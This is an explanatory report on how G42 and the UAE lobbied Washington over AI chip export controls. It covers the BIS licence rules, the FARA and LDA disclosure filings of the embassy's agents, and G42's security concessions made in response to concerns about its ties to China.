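# Lobbying by G42 and the United Arab Emirates in Washington over AI chip export rules

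## G42, the chip export rules and the lobbying disclosure laws

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The advanced chips in its data centres come mostly from American designers, above all Nvidia. Under US export controls, sellers have needed the US government's permission to ship those chips to the UAE. Since 2023, G42, the Emirati government and American companies that want to do business with them have lobbied to make that permission easier to get.

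G42 needs US export permission to get most of the chips it plans to install at a new AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the campus in May 2025. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about what five big nuclear reactors produce, and the first phase would be one gigawatt. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest such deployment outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners.

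Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. Peng Xiao is its group chief executive. Its cloud subsidiary is Core42. Outside investors have included Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Silver Lake, an American private-equity firm. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*), and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board.

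MGX, a second organisation linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, also figures in the export rules. It is a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, and its founding partners are G42 and Mubadala. This overlap of company, fund and government matters for export control because officials want to know who really controls a buyer. It also matters for lobbying disclosure because American law requires more disclosure from people who work for a foreign government than from those who work for a private foreign company.

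### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations and grants licences under them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the recipient. BIS gives each controlled product a classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a, and a weaker class falls under 3A090.b. BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups, with close partners in Group A and countries that raise a specific concern in Group D. Within Group D, D:3 covers chemical and biological weapons, D:4 covers missile technology and D:5 covers US arms embargoes. A sale to an otherwise friendly country can still require a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent company or intends a military use.

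When the regulations require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The exporter is normally the American seller or cloud company, so G42 often depends on another company's application. BIS consults other departments and follows a published review policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial, and it can attach conditions to a licence. Some shipments qualify for a "licence exception", a standing permission that lets an exporter who meets its terms ship without applying. A company that wants more chips can therefore press for a decision on one application or for a change in the regulations.

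### The rules from 2023 to 2025

BIS first imposed the licence requirement that covered the UAE on November 17, 2023, according to Wise of the law firm Crowell & Moring. China was the main target. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how BIS used the 2023 changes to close gaps that had let Nvidia design chips for China just below the earlier thresholds. But the requirement also covered countries from which chips might be diverted, meaning that controlled chips, or remote use of them, would pass to someone the export rules exclude. BIS required a licence for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that were also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4, as the law firm Covington explains, so its place on a missile-technology list brought its data centres under the chip controls.

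The Biden administration issued the far broader AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, with a compliance date of May 15, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to the whole world, then relaxed it by country. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips under a new licence exception. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most countries fell in between, and The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, counted the UAE in this second tier.

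BIS set a national ceiling for each country in the second tier. It measured computing power in "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Under the regulation, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume approval of licence applications for each country up to a cumulative 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and deny applications beyond that. A government that gave Washington formal assurances could receive up to double its allocation. Under an exception for small orders, one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

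The law firm Steptoe puts these limits at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country and 1,700 per buyer. The small orders do not count toward the national limit. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 50,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the power planned for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so staying within the same limit on computing power would use even less of the site's capacity.

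For larger projects, BIS could also approve a data-centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", subject to security and reporting requirements. American cloud companies could seek a universal authorisation for sites in many countries, while a company such as G42 would have needed a national one for each country where it operated. Eligibility also depended on where a company was headquartered. A G42 data centre in France could not have used the exception open to French companies, because its parent was in Abu Dhabi.

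None of this took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date and the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. As of July 2026, BIS had neither legally rescinded the rule nor issued new regulations in its place, according to Covington, although the Congressional Research Service had counted it as rescinded in August 2025. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

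Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the May announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress and allows Congress to vote to overturn them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet subject to review under the act, but that the order not to enforce was a rule. BIS had not submitted that order to Congress.

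The end of enforcement removed the ceiling for Emirati buyers, but shipments to them still needed licences. BIS went back to the country coverage of its 2023 licence requirement, and the UAE was still in Country Group D:4.

On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the approval the same day. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. A GB300 has well over twice the TPP of an H100, so G42's approval exceeded the basic allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the entire UAE through 2027. G42 said it would run the chips under a compliance system called the Regulated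 Technology Environment, and AI Spectrum India quotes Peng Xiao promising that the company would match in the United States whatever it built at home.

### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which includes some of its most trusted trading partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS based the decision on military ties, including Emirati help in Operation Epic Fury, and on the UAE's own export controls. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also cites the UAE's reaffirmed commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

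The UAE's membership of Country Group A:5 would ordinarily have exempted chip shipments from the licence requirement as BIS now enforces it. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway, except for shipments whose final recipient and every end user are on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization, for military and other sensitive goods |
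|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Only with separate approval | Only with separate approval |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No |

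Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Listed companies remain subject to the controls on end uses and end users, so a shipment for a customer headquartered in China can still need a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), objected to press reports that military goods and computing hardware had simply become licence-free. The licence requirement remains for most sensitive goods, but more exceptions to it are available.

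MGX has a weaker position than G42. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews.com, notes that MGX appears in only one sentence of a 17-page document. In that sentence, BIS states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. A licence application is still required, and BIS can refuse it.

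G42's better terms give it open access for 270 days, until April 6, 2027. BIS explains in the preamble that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for authorisation to stay on the list. It does not define a US company. Elsewhere in the rule BIS calls Microsoft, Oracle and the other American firms on the list "U.S.-headquartered", so it may mean that G42 must move its headquarters to the United States. Under the binding text, however, the permission expires automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Read literally, this means that even a move to the United States would not be enough unless BIS also issued a notice. BIS gives no reason for the deadline in the preamble, though G42's past ties to China and the talks over American ownership are the obvious background. The deadline gives the company a strong reason to keep talking to Washington.

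BIS issued the July 2026 rule without a public comment period, as export-control law allows. The AI Diffusion Rule had invited comments on a public docket, where anyone could see which companies wanted what. The July 2026 rule has no such docket, so much of the public evidence about who asked for it has to come from lobbying disclosures.

### What lobbyists must disclose

Two federal laws require those disclosures. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 in response to Nazi propaganda, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) in 1995 to cover ordinary lobbying. FARA applies to people who act in the United States at the request or under the direction of a "foreign principal", which can be a government, a company or an individual abroad. It covers political activity, publicity work, handling money and representing the principal's interests before American officials.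 The LDA covers paid lobbying above minimum dollar amounts. It counts someone as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying.

| | FARA | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Agents of foreign principals, with no minimum fee | Lobbying firms earning more than $3,500 a quarter from a client; organisations spending more than $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbyists |
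| When | Within 10 days of agreeing to act | Within 45 days of the first contact or the hiring |
| Where the forms go | Justice Department | Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate |
| Regular report | Supplemental statement every six months | Quarterly report |
| Contacts | Whom the agent contacted, when and about what | Which chamber or agency, and the issues; no dates or names of officials |
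| Money | Itemised receipts and spending | A total, rounded to the nearest $10,000 |
| Documents | The contract, and material the agent distributes | None |

Suppose a Washington firm under contract to the UAE embassy calls a senator's chief of staff to argue for faster chip licences. FARA applies because the firm is trying to influence policy for a foreign government, and its next supplemental statement should record the call. If the firm makes the same call for G42 and has registered under the LDA, its quarterly report might show that it lobbied the Senate on export controls and how much it earned, but would not name the chief of staff.

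FARA exempts agents of private foreign companies who register under the LDA, so their firms can file the lighter form. Justice Department regulations deny the exemption where a foreign government or political party is the principal beneficiary of the work. This test is easy to apply to most foreign manufacturers but harder for G42, because its chairman is a senior government official and the UAE treats the company as its national champion in AI. Cheaper chips help both G42's business and the state's plans, so a lawyer has to judge which benefit is greater, and people outside the firm usually don't see the reasoning.

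FARA also exempts private, non-political activity in trade or commerce. This covers an executive who asks BIS about the status of an application under a policy nobody is disputing, but asking BIS to change the policy is political activity and falls outside the basic trade exemption. Another part of the exemption can still cover some political work for a foreign company, even a state-owned one. The work must directly further the company's real commercial operations, and it must not be directed by a foreign government or directly promote a foreign government's political interests.

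FARA exempts accredited diplomats and, on certain conditions, other officials of foreign governments, and the LDA does not count officials' contacts on their governments' behalf as lobbying. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) credited "sustained engagement between both governments". The Emirati ambassador's own meetings in that engagement required no filing under either law. Sheikh Tahnoon's dinner with President Trump at the White House in March 2025, which the public knows about because the participants chose to publicise it, also required no filing, because he came as a government official. Tahnoon is both the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, and the law has no mechanism for separating what he says in one role from what he says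 in the other.

Criminal enforcement of FARA has narrowed. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, but on February 5, 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign government actors. She told the Justice Department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Lobbyists must still register, but one who leaves a meeting about chip licences out of a report now has little reason to fear prosecution.

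Criminal cases had been difficult even before that. Prosecutors charged Tom Barrack, Trump's friend and fundraiser, with acting as an unregistered agent of the UAE under a related statute, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Civil enforcement is also limited, because FARA provides for court orders but no civil fines. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in the Justice Department's suit against the casino developer Steve Wynn, that the government cannot compel people to register after they have stopped working for the foreign principal.

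## What the lobbying filings show: firms, payments and contacts

The UAE embassy in Washington employs the law firm Akin Gump and several smaller firms and consultants, and they report their work under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Most of the work they disclose concerns trade, regional security and arms sales. Two of Akin Gump's subcontractors logged 345 contacts for the embassy between February 2025 and June 2026. None of the entries mentions chips or export controls, and only two mention Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary.

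### The embassy's registered agents

Everything-PR, a public-relations trade site, reports in *Egypt's Washington PR Firms Are Paid by the UAE* that Akin Gump has represented the embassy since 2007. It also reports that the embassy paid the firm $5,954,638 over 14 months in 2023 and 2024, or about $425,000 a month. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), which covers the period to the end of June 2025, lists the embassy as a continuing client. So does its *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which the firm filed three weeks after BIS issued the July 2026 rule.

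Two smaller firms have worked for the embassy under Akin Gump. American Defense International described its job in both its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) and its *Supplemental Statement* (2026) as helping with legislation and policy that could affect the UAE, including military sales and the war in Yemen.

The second subcontractor, the law firm Gilliland & McKinney, reported a longer list of subjects. In its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) for the six months to April 2025 and a second *Supplemental Statement* (2025) for the six months to October, it reported advising on foreign investment, cybersecurity and "sanctions and export control compliance and programs", among other things. The firm had changed its name to GMI Counsel Firm by the time of its *Supplemental Statement* (2026). It stopped working for the embassy on June 11, 2026, a month before the rule, according to its final *Supplemental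 Statement* (2026).

Akin Gump itself may also have advised on export controls. The firm listed sanctions and export controls among its subjects in a statement of February 6, 2025, according to OZJF's *What the UAE record shows*, a web page about Emirati influence in Washington. That fits what Gilliland & McKinney reported, but neither description mentions chips. Export controls cover many kinds of goods, and compliance advice is normally about following the rules rather than changing them.

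FGS Global, a communications firm, has a contract with a different Emirati client, the UAE's mission to the United Nations in New York. Under FGS Global's *Exhibit B* (2025), the mission agreed to pay $55,000 a month for media work and strategic advice from June 2025 to June 2026. That comes to $660,000 for a full year, about an eighth of the $5.3 million a year that the trade site Everything-PR reports for FGS's Emirati work. The contract does not cover any work for the embassy and can't confirm the larger figure, which rests on the trade site's account.

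The embassy also hired Wael Soliman, an independent consultant, to run a trade and investment campaign. Soliman reported on the work in a *Supplemental Statement* (2025) and a second *Supplemental Statement* (2026).

| Firm and FARA number | Period | Sum | Stated task | Chips, AI or export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akin Gump, 3492 | March 2023 to May 2024 | $5,954,638, according to Everything-PR | Policy advice, including on military cooperation (February 2025 statement, according to OZJF) | Export controls, in the same statement, according to OZJF |
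| American Defense International, 6567 | February to July 2025 | $330,000 | Legislation, military sales, Yemen | Two contacts about a meeting with Core42 |
| American Defense International, 6567 | August 2025 to January 2026 | $275,000 | Same | None |
| Gilliland & McKinney, 6673 | November 2024 to April 2025 | $192,825 | Policy and legal advice | Export control compliance, in the task only |
| Gilliland & McKinney, 6673 | May to October 2025 | $211,905 | Same | Same |
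| GMI Counsel Firm, 6673 | November 2025 to April 2026 | $264,190 | Same, plus Iran and Sudan | Same |
| GMI Counsel Firm, 6673 | May 1 to June 11, 2026 | $55,915 | Same, plus Iran and Sudan | Same |
| FGS Global, 5666 (UN mission) | June 2025 to June 2026 | $55,000 a month, as agreed | Communications advice | None |
| Soliman, 7530 | February to July 2025 | $153,476 | Trade and investment campaign | A chatbot for the campaign |
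| Soliman, 7530 | August 2025 to January 2026 | $145,272 | Same | None |

### Why the sums do not add up to a total

Adding up the table could count some money twice. Akin Gump paid American Defense International's fees, in multiples of $55,000. If Akin Gump reports everything the embassy pays it as income, those fees appear in both firms' statements. Gilliland & McKinney listed the payer as the embassy "on behalf of" Akin Gump, which leaves unclear which of the two sent the money. The two subcontractors together reported $1,329,835 between November 2024 and June 2026, and some or all of that may already be in Akin Gump's figures.

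In the year to October 2025, Gilliland & McKinney received $404,730, of which $112,490 was for legal services that the firm classed as not registrable under FARA. It did not describe those services, so the filings do not show whether they included advice on chip licences.

The table also omits the cost of the campaign's advertising and design work. The embassy paid those vendors directly, so Soliman reported no expenses. The firms' reporting periods differ too. Akin Gump's end in June and December, American Defense International's in July and January, and Gilliland & McKinney's in April and October. Calculating a figure for 2025 would mean splitting the statements payment by payment.

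### The UAE Preferred campaign

Soliman's campaign, UAE Preferred, has a website, a newsletter and a LinkedIn page that promote economic ties between the UAE and the United States. Soliman designed and oversaw the campaign for the embassy's Trade and Investment Office and reported receiving $298,748 over the year.

That total appears to consist of an agreed consulting fee of $200,000, $90,000 for an interactive trade map, and $8,748 for travel and other expenses. This breakdown is an inference, because Soliman reported one $45,000 payment as the first of two for the map but described the second $45,000 only as a scheduled payment under the consulting contract.

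In the first filing, Soliman listed reports on trade and jobs in each of the 50 states, an investment tracker and plans for a video series. The filing's only mention of AI is a chatbot that would answer questions about the economic partnership. Soliman logged contacts with embassy staff, FGS Global, a creative agency called REQ, the news outlet Al-Monitor, and people from various industries in the UAE, but none with American officials.

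Soliman nevertheless answered "yes" to the question about political activity. FARA's broad definition of the term includes attempts to influence part of the American public on foreign policy or a foreign government's interests. Soliman described material for "U.S. business and policy audiences" and said it was limited to trade and investment.

In the second filing, Soliman listed nearly the same services but answered "no" to the same question about political activity, without explaining the change. An agent who reports no political activity does not have to fill in the log of political contacts, so the second filing has none. It covers August 2025 to January 2026, the six months in which the Commerce Department approved chips for G42.

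The UAE Preferred site promoted G42 and carried the ambassador's statement on that approval. Soliman was still under contract at the time, but the filing does not show who wrote or posted either item. A statement welcoming an export-control decision in favour of the UAE's national AI champion is harder to place outside political activity than a page of trade statistics.

FARA agents must file copies of such material and label it as the work of a foreign agent. In the first filing, Soliman answered "no" on both points.

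### What the contacts were about

The table below sorts the 345 contacts of American Defense International and Gilliland & McKinney by the purpose each firm gave. Entries that list several purposes count under Core42 or arms sales if they mention either, and otherwise under the first purpose listed.

| Stated purpose | American Defense International | Gilliland & McKinney, later GMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
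| Trade and investment | 0 | 121 | 121 |
| Meetings with no specific subject | 20 | 93 | 113 |
| Regional security and relations between the two countries | 9 | 54 | 63 |
| Arms sales or the annual defence bill | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Congressional trips to the UAE | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Core42 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 270 | 345 |

The two Core42 entries record emails that American Defense International sent to five members of Senator Andy Kim's staff on July 23 and 25, 2025. The firm listed the purpose of both as a meeting with the UAE ambassador and Core42. The emails came two months after the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled and four months before the Commerce Department approved G42's chips. Chip exports are an obvious possible subject, but the firm didn't say what the meeting was about or whether it took place.

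The emails show that the embassy's paid agents were helping a G42 company reach a senator. The public can see this because the embassy was the client and the work came under FARA. An LDA report would not have named Kim's office.

Arms sales took up much more of American Defense International's time. In the first half of 2025, members of Congress introduced resolutions of disapproval, which can be used to try to block a sale, and the firm contacted several offices about them. It also contacted congressional staff about possible amendments to the defence bill that would restrict arms transfers to the UAE. The log includes a July 13 call to Representative Mike Rogers's chief of staff, a contact that also appears in the Washington Examiner's *Registrants Political Activities as of 10/21/2025* (2025).

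Seven later entries, in the firm's filing for the six months to January 2026, are less clear because the firm gave their purpose only as amendments to the House defence bill. Given the earlier contacts, the subject was most likely arms transfers. But an amendment on chip exports would also fit that description, so the entries do not rule out lobbying on chips.

"Trade and investment" is an even broader label. Gilliland & McKinney used it for dozens of requests for meetings between embassy staff and congressional offices. In October 2025 the firm also logged 20 contacts with Senator Maria Cantwell's office about possible trade agreements with Middle Eastern countries. Chips could easily have come up in a conversation about investment, since BIS later cited Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure as one of its reasons for easing the rules. The firm would not necessarily have recorded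 any mention of them.

In early March 2026, GMI Counsel Firm logged 17 emails to congressional staff about the ambassador's statements on Iranian attacks against the UAE. BIS later cited Emirati military help as a reason for the July rule. The emails may have built goodwill that helped on other issues, but nothing in the log connects them to chips.

The firm also logged a March 2026 discussion of draft legislation titled "UAE Accountability Act", which could have hurt the UAE. The log does not describe the draft's contents.

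Nearly all of these contacts were with Congress. Neither firm logged a contact with BIS, which had the power to change the chip rules. American Defense International spoke once to a State Department official about weapons sales. GMI had one meeting with a Commerce Department official, in December 2025. The stated subject was commercial and investment issues, and the official was about to become the principal commercial officer at the US consulate in Dubai. Emirati diplomats could raise chip licences with the administration themselves without filing anything.

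The number of entries is also a poor measure of effort. Gilliland & McKinney usually made a separate entry for each staff member it emailed, while American Defense International put all five of Kim's staff in a single entry. Under Gilliland & McKinney's method, the two Core42 emails would have been ten entries. The count also leaves out Akin Gump and FGS Global, which report their contacts separately, so two is a minimum for all the embassy's agents.

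FARA registrants must also disclose their political donations. American Defense International reported dozens by Michael Herson, including some to politicians whose offices the firm contacted for the UAE. Herson gave $10,000 to Representative Steve Scalise's leadership fund in January 2026, and the firm contacted Scalise's staff in the same six-month period. Registrants report that they make these donations with their own money and on their own behalf. The filings do not link any of the donations to the UAE's requests or to chips.

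### Lobbyists for G42 itself

American Defense International, Soliman, and Gilliland & McKinney each named the embassy as their only foreign principal, so their filings do not show whether G42, Core42 or MGX paid lobbyists directly. Any Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) reports by such lobbyists would name the company as the client.

That name is needed to tie a payment to G42. American chipmakers and cloud companies were lobbying on the same rules, so a lobbying report that lists AI chips and export controls among its issues could just as easily belong to one of them.

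## How G42 answered fears that its chips would reach China

G42 had done business with China for years, so everyone who lobbied for it faced the objection that Chinese companies or the Chinese military might end up using the American chips in its data centres. They could get the chips through smuggling or, more simply, rent access to them remotely.

### The allegations and the denial

In a letter of January 3, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist. Companies on that list need the government's permission to obtain American technology. Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked for an explanation by February 2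 if the department decided against listing any of the G42 companies.

Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and BGI, two Chinese companies already under American restrictions. He warned that Huawei, which makes telecoms and computing equipment, might get advanced hardware or cloud computing through G42. He also feared that G42 would help BGI, a genetics company, exploit data it had collected from Americans. BIS had put some BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023 because their genetic data could help the Chinese government monitor people.

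He also made allegations about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Gallagher wrote that Peng Xiao operated or had ties to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. Peng Xiao had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter, and was executive director of a Pegasus company in Beijing. (This Pegasus has no connection with the Israeli spyware of the same name.)

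Gallagher based his claims about this network on unidentified "documents reviewed by the Committee" and cited press reports elsewhere in the letter. He described a risk of diversion but gave no example of a controlled chip that had reached China through G42. Only Gallagher signed the letter, but Andy Kim, then a House member, also sat on the committee. In July 2025, the embassy's lobbyists emailed Kim's Senate staff about Core42.

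G42 replied on January 11 with its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which also answered a November 2023 news report about its Chinese links. The company "categorically" denied the allegations of ties to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex". It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies and called them standard practice for a global technology business. It said its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been to align fully with its American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies".

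G42's later actions seem inconsistent with the 2022 date. According to The Washington Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, G42 entered a new partnership with BGI on the Emirati Genome Program in March 2023. Peng Xiao did not promise to phase out Huawei hardware until December 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. G42 might answer that it did not count genomics as advanced technology, or that replacing a supplier takes time. But its statement did not address these points or the specific allegations about Peng Xiao.

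### What G42 gave up

American officials had pressed G42 in private before Gallagher wrote his letter. White House officials reportedly raised concerns with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023, according to the Washington Institute. By December, Peng Xiao was saying publicly that the company had to choose, telling the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides."

In February 2024 G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its holdings in Chinese companies, including an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. The only public evidence of the sale was G42's own statement. A stake in ByteDance would not have given China access to G42's chips, so selling it did more to show that G42 had sided with the United States than to protect the chips.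 G42 was rewarded two months later, when Microsoft invested in the company. Al-Monitor's *With China rivalry in mind, UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon hits tech reset* (2024) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the investment grew out of private talks in which G42 agreed with the US government to divest from China.

Removing Huawei equipment had more to do with security, because Huawei had supplied servers and other hardware for G42's data centres. G42 removed the equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. An inspector can check such a promise fairly easily by looking in the server racks. But the promise covered only G42. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat had hired Huawei to build 5G towers in 2019, and the Washington Institute counted further Emirati deals with Huawei in 2023 and February 2024.

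Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came with a binding security agreement, which the companies developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. This gave G42 its first outside checker, but Microsoft had a large investment in the company and a commercial interest in the partnership's success.

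The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, wanted much stronger protections before the second, which would involve exporting that technology to the UAE. In a letter included in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing*, they asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to unnamed entities linked to China, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls.

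The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar now chaired, was less one-sided in its public summary, *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024). It acknowledged that the deal could benefit American business and relations with the UAE, and that G42 had announced a break with "some problematic Chinese entities". The Biden administration supported the partnership and, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), granted G42 licences for Nvidia chips under the company's security measures.

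G42 says it developed its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), under the guidance of both governments and drew on a US government catalogue of cybersecurity controls. The RTE includes staff screening, continuous logging, limits on physical and digital access, and separation of regulated systems from others.

Semafor gives more detail, much of it apparently from the company. G42 uses only Western hardware in its Emirati data centres and keeps the computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling, so that an attacker cannot break into them through a less secure device. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. It also monitors computing use for signs that a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

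G42 still had to wait for its chips after taking these measures. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle but reportedly left G42 out. It approved exports to G42 the following month, with conditions that made the company answerable to the Commerce Department as well as to Microsoft. Semafor had reported in October that G42's protocols already met industry standards and that the company had little left to add. If so, factors other than security probably also affected the timing.

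On February 23, 2026, G42 announced a further plan, the assurance compute framework, which would continuously record where each advanced American chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee the next day. He called it a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

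That description was generous, because G42 had only announced its "intent to develop and implement" the system. Officials could use it to check the company's claims only once it was running, and only if G42 gave them enough of the underlying data.

A Democratic member also asked Helberg about G42's past ties to China. He replied that "to the best of his knowledge" G42 had severed them, and that the government had done thorough due diligence, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost from the Gulf business outlet AGBI.

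Less than five months later, BIS let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence. The agency did not mention the monitoring plan when it explained the rule, and G42's entry on the list of approved recipients, as published in the Federal Register, has no monitoring condition. This may matter in practice because G42 describes the RTE as a way to comply with licence obligations, and chips bought without a licence have no licence conditions. The general controls on end users still apply, and the two governments may have other agreements that require monitoring.

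### The blocked meetings of July 2024

Congress had trouble checking G42's promises for itself. Staff of the Select Committee planned to meet G42 executives and Emirati officials during a visit to the region from July 16 to 19, 2024, to discuss the transfer of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the meetings were canceled. An unnamed congressional spokesperson who had been briefed on the cancellations told Alper, of Reuters, that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings. The spokesperson said the refusal had left the committee with even more concerns.

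The embassy replied that it had learned of the trip at the last minute and that Emirati officials had already met the committee's members and staff several times on the issue, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. Late notice could explain why officials were unavailable, but it does not settle whether the ambassador stopped G42's own executives from attending.

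G42 at first referred questions about the episode to the UAE government. It later told Reuters that it was working with its partners "to comply with the highest global standards", according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Collaborates with U.S. Partners to Meet Global AI Standards*. Leaving the first answer to the government was an odd choice for a company that presents itself as an ordinary commercial enterprise, and it made G42's decisions harder to distinguish from the state's.

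### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

The UAE also had a less public way to learn what Washington wanted. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether the US could trust G42 with advanced technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of that report, *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the American embassy and examined G42's leadership, partnerships and security practices, including Peng Xiao's record and the company's past links with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses.

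Gannon's role then grew beyond collecting intelligence. Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington expected before it would let G42 have sensitive American technology. G42 later reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese equipment and accepted further security requirements. The Journal reported that the operation helped ease suspicions of the company. The Jerusalem Post does not say in its summary which demands Gannon passed on, or how much his judgement influenced later decisions about chips.

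If the account is right, G42's concessions were partly a response to a list from American officials. This would help explain why the company made so many of the changes the government wanted in the months before the Microsoft deal. It would also mean that some of the most important conversations about G42's access to chips took place through an intelligence channel, so lobbying disclosures probably would not include them.

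### Would refusing chips push the UAE towards Beijing?

G42's supporters argued that refusing to sell would be riskier than selling with conditions. They said that if the UAE could not buy American chips, it would turn to Chinese technology, and Washington would lose the business and its influence over Emirati data centres. Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar argument about American allies in general when they lobbied against the Biden administration's export rules, according to Combs.

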